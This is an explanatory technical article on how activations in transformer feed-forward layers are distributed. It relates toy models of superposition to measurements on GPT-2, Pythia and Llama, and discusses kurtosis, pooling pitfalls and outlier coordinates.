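# How activations in language models' feed-forward layers are distributed, and what this says about toy models

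## The feed-forward layer and the toy models built to explain it

For every token (a word or a piece of one) it reads, a large language model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A large share of them arise in the model's feed-forward layers, where in many models most of the activations for a given token are zero or close to it, while a few are large. Engineers care about this because a processor can skip a multiplication by zero. It also matters to researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network's internal numbers mean. Much of their theory comes from toy models, which are networks small enough for a person to understand completely. In building these toy models, researchers assume a particular distribution for the things a network represents. Measurements on real language models can be used to check that assumption, though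 less directly than it first appears.

### Inside the layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers, which many papers call multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each token's vector separately. They expand it into a longer hidden vector, apply a simple nonlinear function to each number there, and project the result back to the original length. Leaving out the constant terms (biases) that some models add, the formula is

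FF(x) = V σ(Kx)

where x is the token's vector as the layer receives it, K is the matrix that expands it, σ is the nonlinear function and V is the matrix that projects back. The hidden vector is typically four times as long as x, according to Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. In T5-Base, a text model from Google, x has 768 numbers and the hidden vector 3,072.

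Each coordinate of the hidden vector is a neuron. Neuron i owns one row of K, written kᵢ, and one column of V, written vᵢ, so the layer's output is a sum over neurons:

FF(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

The neuron's pre-activation is kᵢ·x, and its activation is σ(kᵢ·x). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes kᵢ as a key that the input matches to some degree, and vᵢ as the value that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. A token passing through the twelve layers of T5-Base's encoder produces 36,864 activations.

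Three choices of σ are common. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). GELU and SiLU look like ReLU with the corner rounded off. For negative inputs they dip slightly below zero, to minimums of about −0.17 and −0.28 respectively, then rise back towards it as the input becomes more negative. A ReLU layer therefore produces exact zeros, which can be counted directly, while a GELU or SiLU layer produces small numbers, so counting near-zero activations requires choosing a cutoff. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) replaced GELU with ReLU in a vision transformer so that they could count zeros. Its accuracy on a large image-classification task fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Most recent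 language models use gated layers, in which the activation is the product of a SiLU output and a second linear projection of x.

### Features, and neurons that respond to several of them

Anyone who has a model's weights can print its activations, but no list of its features comes with the model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this token refers to Martin Luther King". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the concept hard to define in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper on which most of the later theory builds. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it admits arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because a network might track a chemical structure that no chemist has named. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently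 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

Another assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the network's vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

If every feature's direction coincided with a neuron, interpreting a network would be easy, because one could read each neuron separately. Neurons that match a single feature exist, but they seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal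 directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network that uses almost orthogonal directions can represent more features, but the features interfere with each other, so a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number h. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and h is the first minus the second. Applying ReLU to h recovers the first feature, and applying it to −h recovers the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features are active together, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If the features are independent, this happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, the shared code has an expected squared error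 of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a code that stores the first feature perfectly and reads the second as zero. The ReLU is essential because the best linear reading of h captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Polysemantic neurons are evidence of superposition, but they don't prove it. In a simple counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along two orthogonal neuron axes and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues also describe small models with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own, in which random initialisation still puts several features on one neuron and training leaves them there.

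Researchers disagree about how badly real neurons mix features. Ye and colleagues compared neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into candidate features. One of their tests measures how accurately a classifier can detect a named property, such as sentiment, from the units' activations. In a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846. This gap is surprisingly small if neurons mix features thoroughly. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so the test does not distinguish very well between a good set of units and an arbitrary one.

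### The standard toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted a setting in which the features are known because the experimenter has made them up. Their model takes a vector x of n feature values, squeezes it into a vector h of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover x. (The letter x now stands for the features, no longer for the input to a feed-forward layer.) The experimenter draws each feature value xᵢ separately: it is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Then

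h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the model gives to feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b is a vector of biases that the model learns along with W. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

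The basic experiment has 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When the features are dense (S = 0), the model behaves like principal component analysis, giving the five most important features a dimension each and dropping the other fifteen. As S rises, it represents more features by letting their directions overlap. Less important features go into superposition first, usually in antipodal pairs, where one direction is exactly the negative of the other, as in the two-feature example. At high sparsity, all the represented features overlap with others, including the most important ones. A comparison model without the ReLU represents only the top five features at every level of sparsity. With five features and two dimensions, the model with the ReLU represents two features when they are dense, four at 80% sparsity, arranged as two antipodal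 pairs, and all five at 90%, arranged as a pentagon.

The loss function explains why. For the linear model it comes down to two competing terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear model the second always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. To see what the ReLU changes, sort the inputs by how many features are active:

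L = (1−S)ⁿ Lₙ + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + Sⁿ L₀

When S is close to 1, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the sum. If only feature i is active, with value 1, its interference with another feature j adds Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)² to the loss. This term is zero whenever the overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, and a slightly negative bias makes it zero for small positive overlaps too. So as long as features seldom occur together, the model can have a lot of interference with little increase in loss.

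Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results and reported this in comments included in the paper. The Redwood group cautioned that the boundary between superposition and no superposition moves a good deal when the activation function changes.

### What the toy model assumes

Elhage and colleagues openly defend the assumptions that features are sparse, outnumber neurons, and differ in importance. The sampling procedure adds several others that get much less discussion. Four assumptions can be checked, at least partly, against the activations of real models.

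- Features are sparse. The case for this is intuitive: most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most are not part of a clause about music. How sparse matters a great deal. With 20 features and S = 0.99, fewer than 2% of inputs have two or more active features. At S = 0.9 it is 61%, and an argument about inputs with a single active feature no longer covers the typical case.
- Features are independent. The weights on L₀, L₁ and the rest come from multiplying separate probabilities. If certain features tend to appear together, inputs with several active features become common even though each feature is rare on its own.
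- Feature values are non-negative, and features resemble one another in scale and frequency. Negative interference is harmless only because a true value is never negative, so the ReLU deletes nothing of worth. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution of values arbitrary and say that an exponential or a power law would be just as natural. The shared value of S is plainly a convenience too. The same authors guess that they themselves come up in far less than one token in a million, which puts them a long way from a feature like "this text is in French".
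- Representation is linear. The model has no way to store a feature except as a direction, because h = Wx is all there is.

### Which part stands for what

| In the toy model | In a language model | Can one measure it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values x | The properties the network represents for a token | No |
| Columns of W | The features' directions | No |
| Importance Iᵢ | How much a feature helps the model's predictions | No |
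| Hidden vector h | The residual stream | Yes |
| Output ReLU and bias | The nonlinearity of a later layer that uses the feature | Yes, but on neurons, not on features |

The toy model's hidden vector h does not correspond to the hidden vector of a feed-forward layer, because no nonlinearity acts on h. Rotating h and adjusting W to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the individual coordinates of h have no special meaning. The residual stream is similar. In a feed-forward layer, σ acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the neurons special directions (a privileged basis) and makes features somewhat more likely to align with them. A histogram of one coordinate of h would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, unlike a histogram of a neuron's activations.

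Elhage and colleagues knew this and tried two variants with a ReLU on the hidden units. The first still had to reproduce its input, and it turned out to have little use for the extra ReLU: given a hidden bias, it shifted its neurons into the positive range, where ReLU does nothing. The second is the better model of a feed-forward layer. It has to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs a nonlinearity:

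h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

In this variant, nonzero feature values are uniform between −1 and 1, so features can be negative. The simplest way to compute |x| uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 neurons, the model cannot do this for every feature. When features are active at least 30% of the time, each neuron responds to a single feature and the model ignores the others. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appear at 10%, and by 0.1% every neuron is highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons have a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Their strongest activations therefore appear to come from one feature, while weaker ones come from a mixture. Researchers had already reported this pattern in language models.

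"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that real networks probably also show superposition and contain both neurons that respond to one feature and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several, but that the neat geometric arrangements may well not carry over. It lists as an open question whether anyone can estimate how sparse a real model's features are.

That question is hard because the assumptions concern features, which nobody observes, while the measurements concern neurons. This gap decides what each measurement can show. Suppose the linear hypothesis holds, and write fⱼ for the value of feature j in a real network and wⱼ for its direction. Then the pre-activation of neuron i is

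kᵢ·x = Σⱼ fⱼ (kᵢ·wⱼ)

which is a weighted sum over every feature whose direction overlaps with kᵢ. The measurement returns the sum, and quite different sets of features can produce the same one.

In the absolute-value model, a neuron's firing rate does not determine how sparse its features are. A neuron that reads q features is active on a share ½(1 − Sᑫ) of inputs. If it reads one feature that is active 10% of the time, it fires on 5% of inputs. If it reads ten features that are each active 1% of the time, it fires on 4.8%, even though these features are active a tenth as often. A neuron can also fire rarely because its threshold is high, without reading any sparse feature. For example, a ReLU neuron is active on about 2.3% of tokens if its pre-activation is Gaussian with a mean two standard deviations below zero.

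## How activation distributions are measured

To measure the distribution of a layer's activations, a researcher runs the model on some text, records the values at one point in the layer, and summarises them with a plot or a statistic. Different choices of text, recording point or summary can produce different shapes from the same model.

### Text, recording point and tokens

Sample sizes vary widely between studies. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) counted active neurons over batches of 8,192 tokens of web text, while Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. The difference matters most for neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on one token in a million has less than a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 8,192 tokens, so it would probably look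 dead. In 100 million tokens it would fire about 100 times. Token counts also overstate the effective size of a sample, because tokens from the same document are not independent draws. For example, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that is active in medical texts. Estimating its distribution requires many medical documents, no matter how much other text the sample contains.

The measured distribution also depends on the kind of text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a kurtosis of 3.66 for GPT-2's neurons on film reviews and 3.94 on encyclopedia entries. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues found that the share of activations a model can do without varies substantially between tasks, so they doubt that a cutoff tuned on one body of text will work on another.

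Next comes the recording point. A gated layer computes

FF(x) = V(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where G and U are two matrices that expand x, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. One can record the input x, the gate σ(Gx), the linear projection Ux, or the product of the last two, which is the layer's vector of activations. Szatkowski and colleagues examined all four. Moving the recording point by one step can change the shape completely. A Gaussian variable with mean zero has a kurtosis of 3, but after a ReLU the same variable has a kurtosis of 5.4.

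Papers use the same terms differently. Many use "activation" for a value in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use "activation sparsity" for the fraction of a neuron's values that are above zero, while Szatkowski and colleagues use it for the fraction of values that are zero. A figure of 5% therefore means rarely active under the first definition and almost always active under the second.

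The last choice before computing statistics is which tokens to keep, because a few tokens can have extreme activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four very large values among roughly 40,000 in the residual stream of Meta's LLaMA2-7B. The largest was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These values occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. *House of Cards* (2024) traces such values to the hidden vector of an early feed-forward layer, so they also appear in histograms of neuron activations.

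Dropping the first token removes the extreme values in some models but not in others. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on later delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of". According to *House of Cards*, in Mistral-7B they appear on the beginning-of-text marker if the input opens with one, and otherwise on the first full stop. Whether dropping the first token works can therefore depend on whether the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is set to add this marker. It is safer to check which tokens have the largest values before dropping any.

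A good reason to report these tokens separately is that their extreme values behave like constants that the models need and carry little information about the text. Sun and colleagues replaced these values with their averages over 100 text sequences, and the models performed almost exactly as before, but performance collapsed when they set the same values to zero.

### Three distributions from one matrix

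The stored numbers form a matrix with one row per token and one column per neuron. This matrix can yield three distributions, and papers do not always specify which one they report.

- The pooled distribution contains every entry of the matrix. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, plotted histograms of this kind for Llama-3-8B. They also used pooled values to set a cutoff below which their method replaces activations with zero.
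- The per-neuron distribution is a single column, that is, one neuron's values over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues computed the mean, skewness and kurtosis of each column of pre-activations. Neuroscientists call the sparseness of a column lifetime sparseness, or selectivity.
- The per-token distribution is a single row, with the values of all neurons for one token. Neuroscientists call its sparseness population sparseness.

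Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's residual stream vector, then averaged over tokens. If features point in random directions, with no preference for the coordinate axes, each vector's coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured averages were far above 3, but after a fixed random rotation of the same vectors, the average was almost exactly 3. The heavy tails therefore depended on the original axes. A kurtosis of 3 in the original coordinates would not have ruled out a preference for those axes, because features with Gaussian values would also produce it.

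Which layer looks sparser can depend on whether activations are counted per token or over a whole batch. In the six-layer ReLU model that Wild and Anderson trained, an average token activates 4.1% of the neurons in the first layer and 3.0% in the last, so the last layer looks slightly sparser. Over a whole batch, however, only 13.3% of the first layer's neurons activate at all, compared with 95.6% of the last layer's. Per-token averages cannot show that the first layer reuses a small group of neurons while the last spreads its activity over nearly all of them.

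### Statistics and their blind spots

The first step should be to plot a histogram with a logarithmic vertical axis. On a linear axis the tail is invisible, because a bar holding one value in 100,000 is too short to see. A logarithmic axis also gives the common families of distributions recognisable outlines. The main weakness of a histogram is that exact zeros all fall in one bar, whose height relative to its neighbours depends on the bin width.

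Skewness and kurtosis each compress the shape into one number. For a variable X with mean μ and standard deviation s,

skewness = E[((X − μ)/s)³]

kurtosis = E[((X − μ)/s)⁴]

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the right tail is heavier. If half of a layer's neurons are skewed right and half left, their average skewness can be zero even though no neuron's distribution is symmetric. Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. Many papers, including *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), subtract 3 so that a Gaussian has a value of zero, and some still call the result simply "kurtosis".

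Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it raises deviations to the fourth power. Adding one value of 100 to a million values from a standard Gaussian raises the kurtosis from 3 to 101. Kurtosis is also unreliable in small samples, because it can never exceed the number of values. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) measured excess kurtosis across neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The average was 2.2 with 66 neurons but −0.7 with samples of 10. A language model has thousands of neurons per layer, which is enough to measure kurtosis across neurons. Measuring it for a single neuron across tokens can require a larger sample, because a neuron that fires on 3% of tokens has only about three nonzero values in a sample of 100 tokens.

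A third approach is to fit families of distributions by maximum likelihood. For each family, one finds the parameters that make the observed values most probable, then compares the fitted families by how probable the data are under each. The table shows four families that come up repeatedly, where z is the distance from the centre divided by a scale parameter.

| Family | Density, up to a constant | Outline on a log scale | Kurtosis |
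|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−z²/2) | Parabola | 3 |
| Logistic | e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)² | Rounded top, straight sides | 4.2 |
| Laplace | exp(−\|z\|) | Tent with a sharp peak | 6 |
| Student-t | (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) | Sides that flatten outwards | 3 + 6/(ν − 4) if ν > 4 |

The Student-t's extra parameter, its degrees of freedom ν, controls how heavy the tails are. When ν is 4 or less, the kurtosis is infinite, so the measured kurtosis tends to keep growing as the sample grows. As ν rises, the Student-t approaches a Gaussian, so it can always match the Gaussian's fit. A report that the Student-t fit better therefore means little without the fitted ν.

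The best-fitting of the four families may still fit badly. Most values lie near the centre, so the comparison depends largely on the fit there, and the family that fits best overall can fit the tail poorly. One alternative is to fit only the tail. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, did this for simulated brain cells by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest 10% of responses. The resulting tail index varied a great deal in some of their simulations, and so did kurtosis. None of the four families in the table suits the output of a ReLU, because a smooth density cannot represent a large share of values that are exactly zero.

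For ReLU layers, the natural statistic is the percentage of non-zero entries, which Li and colleagues used in their work on lazy neurons. This percentage ignores size, so 0.001 and 50 count the same. GELU and SiLU give almost no exact zeros, so one has to count values below a cutoff instead.

Other measures use all the magnitudes and need no cutoff. The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the absolute values with the square root of the sum of squares:

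Hoyer = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

The Hoyer measure runs from 0, when all n magnitudes are equal, to 1, when only one value is nonzero. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequally the total magnitude is distributed across the entries. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common measures against six properties that a sparsity measure should have, and only the Gini index has all six. The Hoyer measure fails one because duplicating every entry of the vector changes its value. This hardly matters at the width of a real layer, where duplicating all 3,072 entries lowers the score by about half a percent.

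The Gini index is also robust to outliers. The single value of 100 that raised kurtosis from 3 to 101 barely changes it. But a moderately high Gini index doesn't show that most neurons are off, since a Gaussian vector with no zeros has an index of 0.41. Szatkowski and colleagues use a different magnitude-based rule. They keep the largest activations up to a set share of their total magnitude, then check whether the model still works.

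### Two sources of heavy tails

Suppose that every neuron in a layer is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, that half of them have a standard deviation of 1, and that the other half have a standard deviation of 3. The pooled variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3s⁴, so the pooled fourth moment is 3(1 + 81)/2 = 123. The pooled kurtosis is

123/5² = 4.92

The pooled kurtosis is well above 3, although no individual neuron has heavy tails. Pooling Gaussian neurons can even produce the families in the table. It gives exactly a Laplace distribution if the neurons' variances follow an exponential distribution, and a Student-t if the variances have another suitable spread. So a pooled histogram can fit a Laplace distribution perfectly even if every neuron in the layer is Gaussian.

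The differences in scale may not affect the network's output. In a gated layer, tripling a neuron's row of U and dividing its column of V by three triples the neuron's activations but leaves the layer's output unchanged. Doing this to half the neurons changes the pooled kurtosis but not the model's output. It also changes which values fall below a pooled cutoff. In the example, a cutoff that removes half of all values removes 72% from the narrow neurons and 28% from the wide ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small activation can have a large effect if its outgoing weights are large, but they found that cutting by magnitude works well in practice.

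Now take a variable that really is sparse, equal to a Gaussian with standard deviation s with probability p and to zero otherwise. Its variance is ps² and its fourth moment is 3ps⁴, so the kurtosis is

3ps⁴/(ps²)² = 3/p

At p = 0.03, the kurtosis is 100. The formula can be used to calculate p from a measured kurtosis only if the variable has this form. For example, a Laplace variable has a kurtosis of 6, for which the formula gives p = 0.5, even though the variable is almost never exactly zero.

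So heavy tails in a pooled histogram can come from sparsity or from unequal scales. Computing the kurtosis of each neuron separately distinguishes the two: it falls back to 3 for the Gaussian neurons but stays at 100 for the sparse ones. Subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before pooling also distinguishes them, and it produces a single histogram. The Gini index does not help, since it also rises with unequal scales, from 0.41 to 0.50 in the example.

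Tokens can differ in scale as well, and this raises the kurtosis of individual neurons. It is therefore worth computing the kurtosis of rows too. With many neurons and tokens, four artificial layers give these values:

| Artificial layer | Pooled | One neuron, many tokens | One token, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, half the neurons three times as wide | 4.92 | 3 | 4.92 |
| Gaussian, all values three times as large on half the tokens | 4.92 | 4.92 | 3 |
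| Each value nonzero with probability 0.03, independently | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same 3% of neurons nonzero on every token | 100 | 3 for active neurons | 100 |

Lehky and colleagues call the situation in the last row pseudosparseness. Each token's values look sparse, but the same few neurons are strongly active every time. They test for this by correlating the whole population's responses to pairs of stimuli, then averaging over the pairs. The average is 0 if each stimulus activates a new random set of neurons, and 1 if the response is always the same. They found values between 0.59 and 0.98 in recordings from several areas of monkey cortex, which many researchers had thought used a sparse code.

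The methods need some adjustment for language models. Brain cells' firing rates cannot be negative, and Dong and colleagues normalise each cell by dividing by its mean rate. A pre-activation can have a mean close to zero, and dividing by it would make the values very large, so it is better to divide by the standard deviation. The correlation test also needs adjusting, because positive and negative values can cancel. In the layer with two groups of Gaussian neurons, this makes the correlation between tokens zero, even though the same neurons produce the large values every time. Correlating absolute values instead gives 0.26, which reflects the neurons' unequal scales.

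## Values before the nonlinearity are close to Gaussian, with heavier tails

Before applying the nonlinearity, a feed-forward layer normalises a token's residual stream vector and multiplies it by the matrix K. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's n coordinates from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models skip the subtraction. Either way, the squared coordinates then average 1, apart from learned scaling factors, so every token enters the layer at the same overall size. This removes one source of heavy tails, the difference in scale between tokens. In tokens with massive activations, it also shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is 2,622, the largest value that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, the vector's root mean square is more than 40, and dividing by it shrinks a coordinate of 0.2 to less than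 0.005.

The pre-activation of neuron i is a weighted sum of the normalised coordinates:

zᵢ = kᵢ·x = Σⱼ kᵢⱼ xⱼ

There are two theoretical reasons to expect such sums to be Gaussian, depending on whether we treat the coordinates or the weights as random.

### Random coordinates

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term, provided the variances are finite and no small group of terms dominates. The approximation improves quickly as terms are added. If n independent terms have equal variances, the excess kurtosis of their sum is their average excess kurtosis divided by n. For example, the sum of 768 independent Laplace coordinates, each with an excess kurtosis of 3, has an excess kurtosis of 0.004. Distinguishing that sum from a Gaussian would take a sample of several million values. The same reasoning applies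 to the residual stream, since each of its coordinates is the sum of contributions from all the earlier layers.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and a sum of terms that are merely uncorrelated need not be close to Gaussian. If Gaussian coordinates are uncorrelated but all three times as large on half of the tokens, every weighted sum has the same kurtosis as a single coordinate, 4.92, however many terms it has. Normalisation can correct a change of scale only if it affects the whole vector. Heavy tails in a pre-activation therefore suggest that a few terms dominate the sum or that many terms grow and shrink together.

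### Random weights

Before training, a program fills K with random numbers, which it draws independently from a distribution with mean zero. Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, work out the consequences for a transformer. They give each entry of K a variance of C/n, where C is a constant that does not depend on the width n. For any fixed token, the pre-activations of different neurons are then uncorrelated, and each has variance

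(C/n) Σⱼ xⱼ² = C

because the squares of the normalised coordinates average 1. If the entries of K are Gaussian, each pre-activation is exactly Gaussian at any width. If they come from a uniform distribution, which is also a common choice, the central limit theorem makes the pre-activations approximately Gaussian.

This argument applies to the distribution across neurons for one token, since each neuron has its own random weights. It doesn't apply to one neuron's values across many tokens, because the weights are then fixed and the shape of the distribution depends on the text.

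In networks without normalisation, the values before the nonlinearity deviate slightly from a Gaussian when the width n is finite. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book by Roberts and Yaida, calculates this deviation as a series in powers of 1/n. Only the Gaussian term remains at infinite width. The first correction gives a "nearly-Gaussian" distribution, and the relative size of this correction depends on L/n, where L is the number of layers.

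A network with no nonlinearity shows where the correction comes from. Given the values in one layer, each value in the next is Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the mean square of the n values below it. This mean square varies a little from one draw of the weights to another, so the next layer's values follow a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances, and such mixtures have heavier tails than a single Gaussian. For a fixed input and Gaussian weights, the kurtosis after L layers is

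3(1 + 2/n)^(L−1)

With the smallest GPT-2 model's width of 768 and 12 layers, this is 3.09. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives the same kind of scaling for transformers, with the variance of their predictions between initialisations proportional to 1/n.

So random weights alone cannot make the tails of a realistically wide transformer much heavier than Gaussian, but training can, because it makes the weights depend on one another and on the text. Roberts and Yaida consider the infinite-width limit a poor model of real networks because a network in that limit cannot learn new representations. Each neuron adds up infinitely many signals, which removes the correlations between neurons that training would otherwise amplify. These correlations survive at finite width, and the first correction to the limit includes their effects. Roberts and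 Yaida expect this correction to describe most practical networks well, since L/n is usually far below 1 (0.016 in the smallest GPT-2 model).

Their nearly Gaussian distribution, however, is over the outputs a network could give for one input if someone trained it many times from new random weights. A histogram of activations from a released model instead covers many tokens with one set of weights.

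### GPT-2 and Pythia

The debate over real models began in early 2023, when researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, plotted histograms of GPT-2's residual stream. They described the values as nearly Gaussian with some extreme outliers, and suggested the central limit theorem as a partial explanation.

Several readers disagreed. One found that exponential curves fitted some of the plots well and Gaussians did not. Another had seen similar tails in his own unpublished work and recommended the logistic distribution. A further objection was that if a language model were a collection of many small, independent heuristics, its activations should be much closer to Gaussian than those plotted. On this view the histograms were evidence against independence, although their authors had emphasised how Gaussian they looked.

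Conjecture's researchers largely accepted the correction. Their follow-up, *Basic facts about language models during training*, places GPT-2's activations between a Gaussian and a logistic distribution. It also examines Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training. Pythia's residual stream starts out roughly Gaussian and becomes logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 training steps. We would expect this if random weights produce the Gaussian shape and training produces the heavier tails.

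Outliers too extreme to fit a logistic distribution appear during the same period. The largest values grow rapidly early in training, then level off or slowly decline. Within the model, they are small in the first couple of blocks, reach full size by the second or third, and shrink again in the last few. Conjecture took this shrinkage as a hint that the outliers have a function, since a model that can remove them so precisely could presumably have learned not to produce them.

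A later analysis fitted a wider range of distribution families to three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, using short generated texts on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as tone or language. In the Pythia models, the logistic or one of two close relatives fitted best in 85% of cases. A Student-t fitted best in another 7.4%, with between 2 and 3.7 degrees of freedom, which makes its kurtosis infinite. In the GPT-2 models, the Student-t fitted best in 37% of cases. The histograms also had small peaks on both sides of the main one, which were clearest for Japanese text. In the final layer of the smallest Pythia model, the distribution had two peaks of almost equal size.

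These fits pool all the coordinates of the residual stream, so they don't show that any single coordinate is logistic. Pooling Gaussian coordinates of unequal scale can produce a logistic shape, just as it can produce a Laplace or a Student-t. The secondary peaks may also come from pooling, if some coordinates are outliers, though the fits alone cannot confirm this. In a model with 768 coordinates, each supplies 0.13% of the pooled values, so a coordinate that stays close to 20 on every token while the others scatter around zero will add a small bump to the histogram at 20.

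The second theoretical argument also requires the weights to be independent. In Pythia, Conjecture found that the feed-forward weights also change from Gaussian to logistic within a few thousand steps. Other models seem to behave differently. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, compares the trained weights of Llama-2-7B with the best-fitting Gaussian. For the feed-forward matrices, the cumulative distributions differ by less than one percentage point on average in every layer. But a Gaussian histogram doesn't show that the entries are independent, because shuffling a matrix's entries destroys its structure without changing the histogram. In GPT-2, whose weights also looked Gaussian at first, the singular values of the weight matrices follow a power law, which independent Gaussian entries would not produce.

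### Coordinates with consistently large values

Outliers in the residual stream tend to occur in the same coordinates on every token. This is puzzling because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, so no coordinate should be special.

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They counted any value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with at least one outlier.

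Their kurtosis test avoids this arbitrary cutoff. Its benchmark is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions has nearly Gaussian coordinates. Such a direction can be generated by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length 1. Sums of these vectors also have nearly Gaussian coordinates, so the much higher kurtosis of the real residual stream means that its extreme values line up with particular coordinates.

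There were several suspects:

- Layer normalisation treats the coordinates individually, because it subtracts their mean and gives each one its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with a single shared scale. Its tails were, if anything, heavier.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated a trained model's weights, its loss barely changed. Training the same model from different random seeds made a much larger difference.
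- Training itself could favour the coordinates. To test this, they trained two models with random rotations built in. In one, all layers used the same rotation whenever they read from or wrote to the residual stream. The kurtosis of the stream fell to almost exactly 3, but the vectors inside the layers, after the rotation, were as heavy-tailed as in an ordinary model. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and the tails nearly disappeared. Both models predicted text as well as the original.

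Transformers do not need special coordinates to work well, but training creates them when all the layers share the same axes. The main remaining suspected cause was Adam, the standard optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tracked kurtosis step by step under Adam and under SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated basis. It reports that the outliers do not depend on Adam's usual setting for how long the size of past gradients affects its updates.

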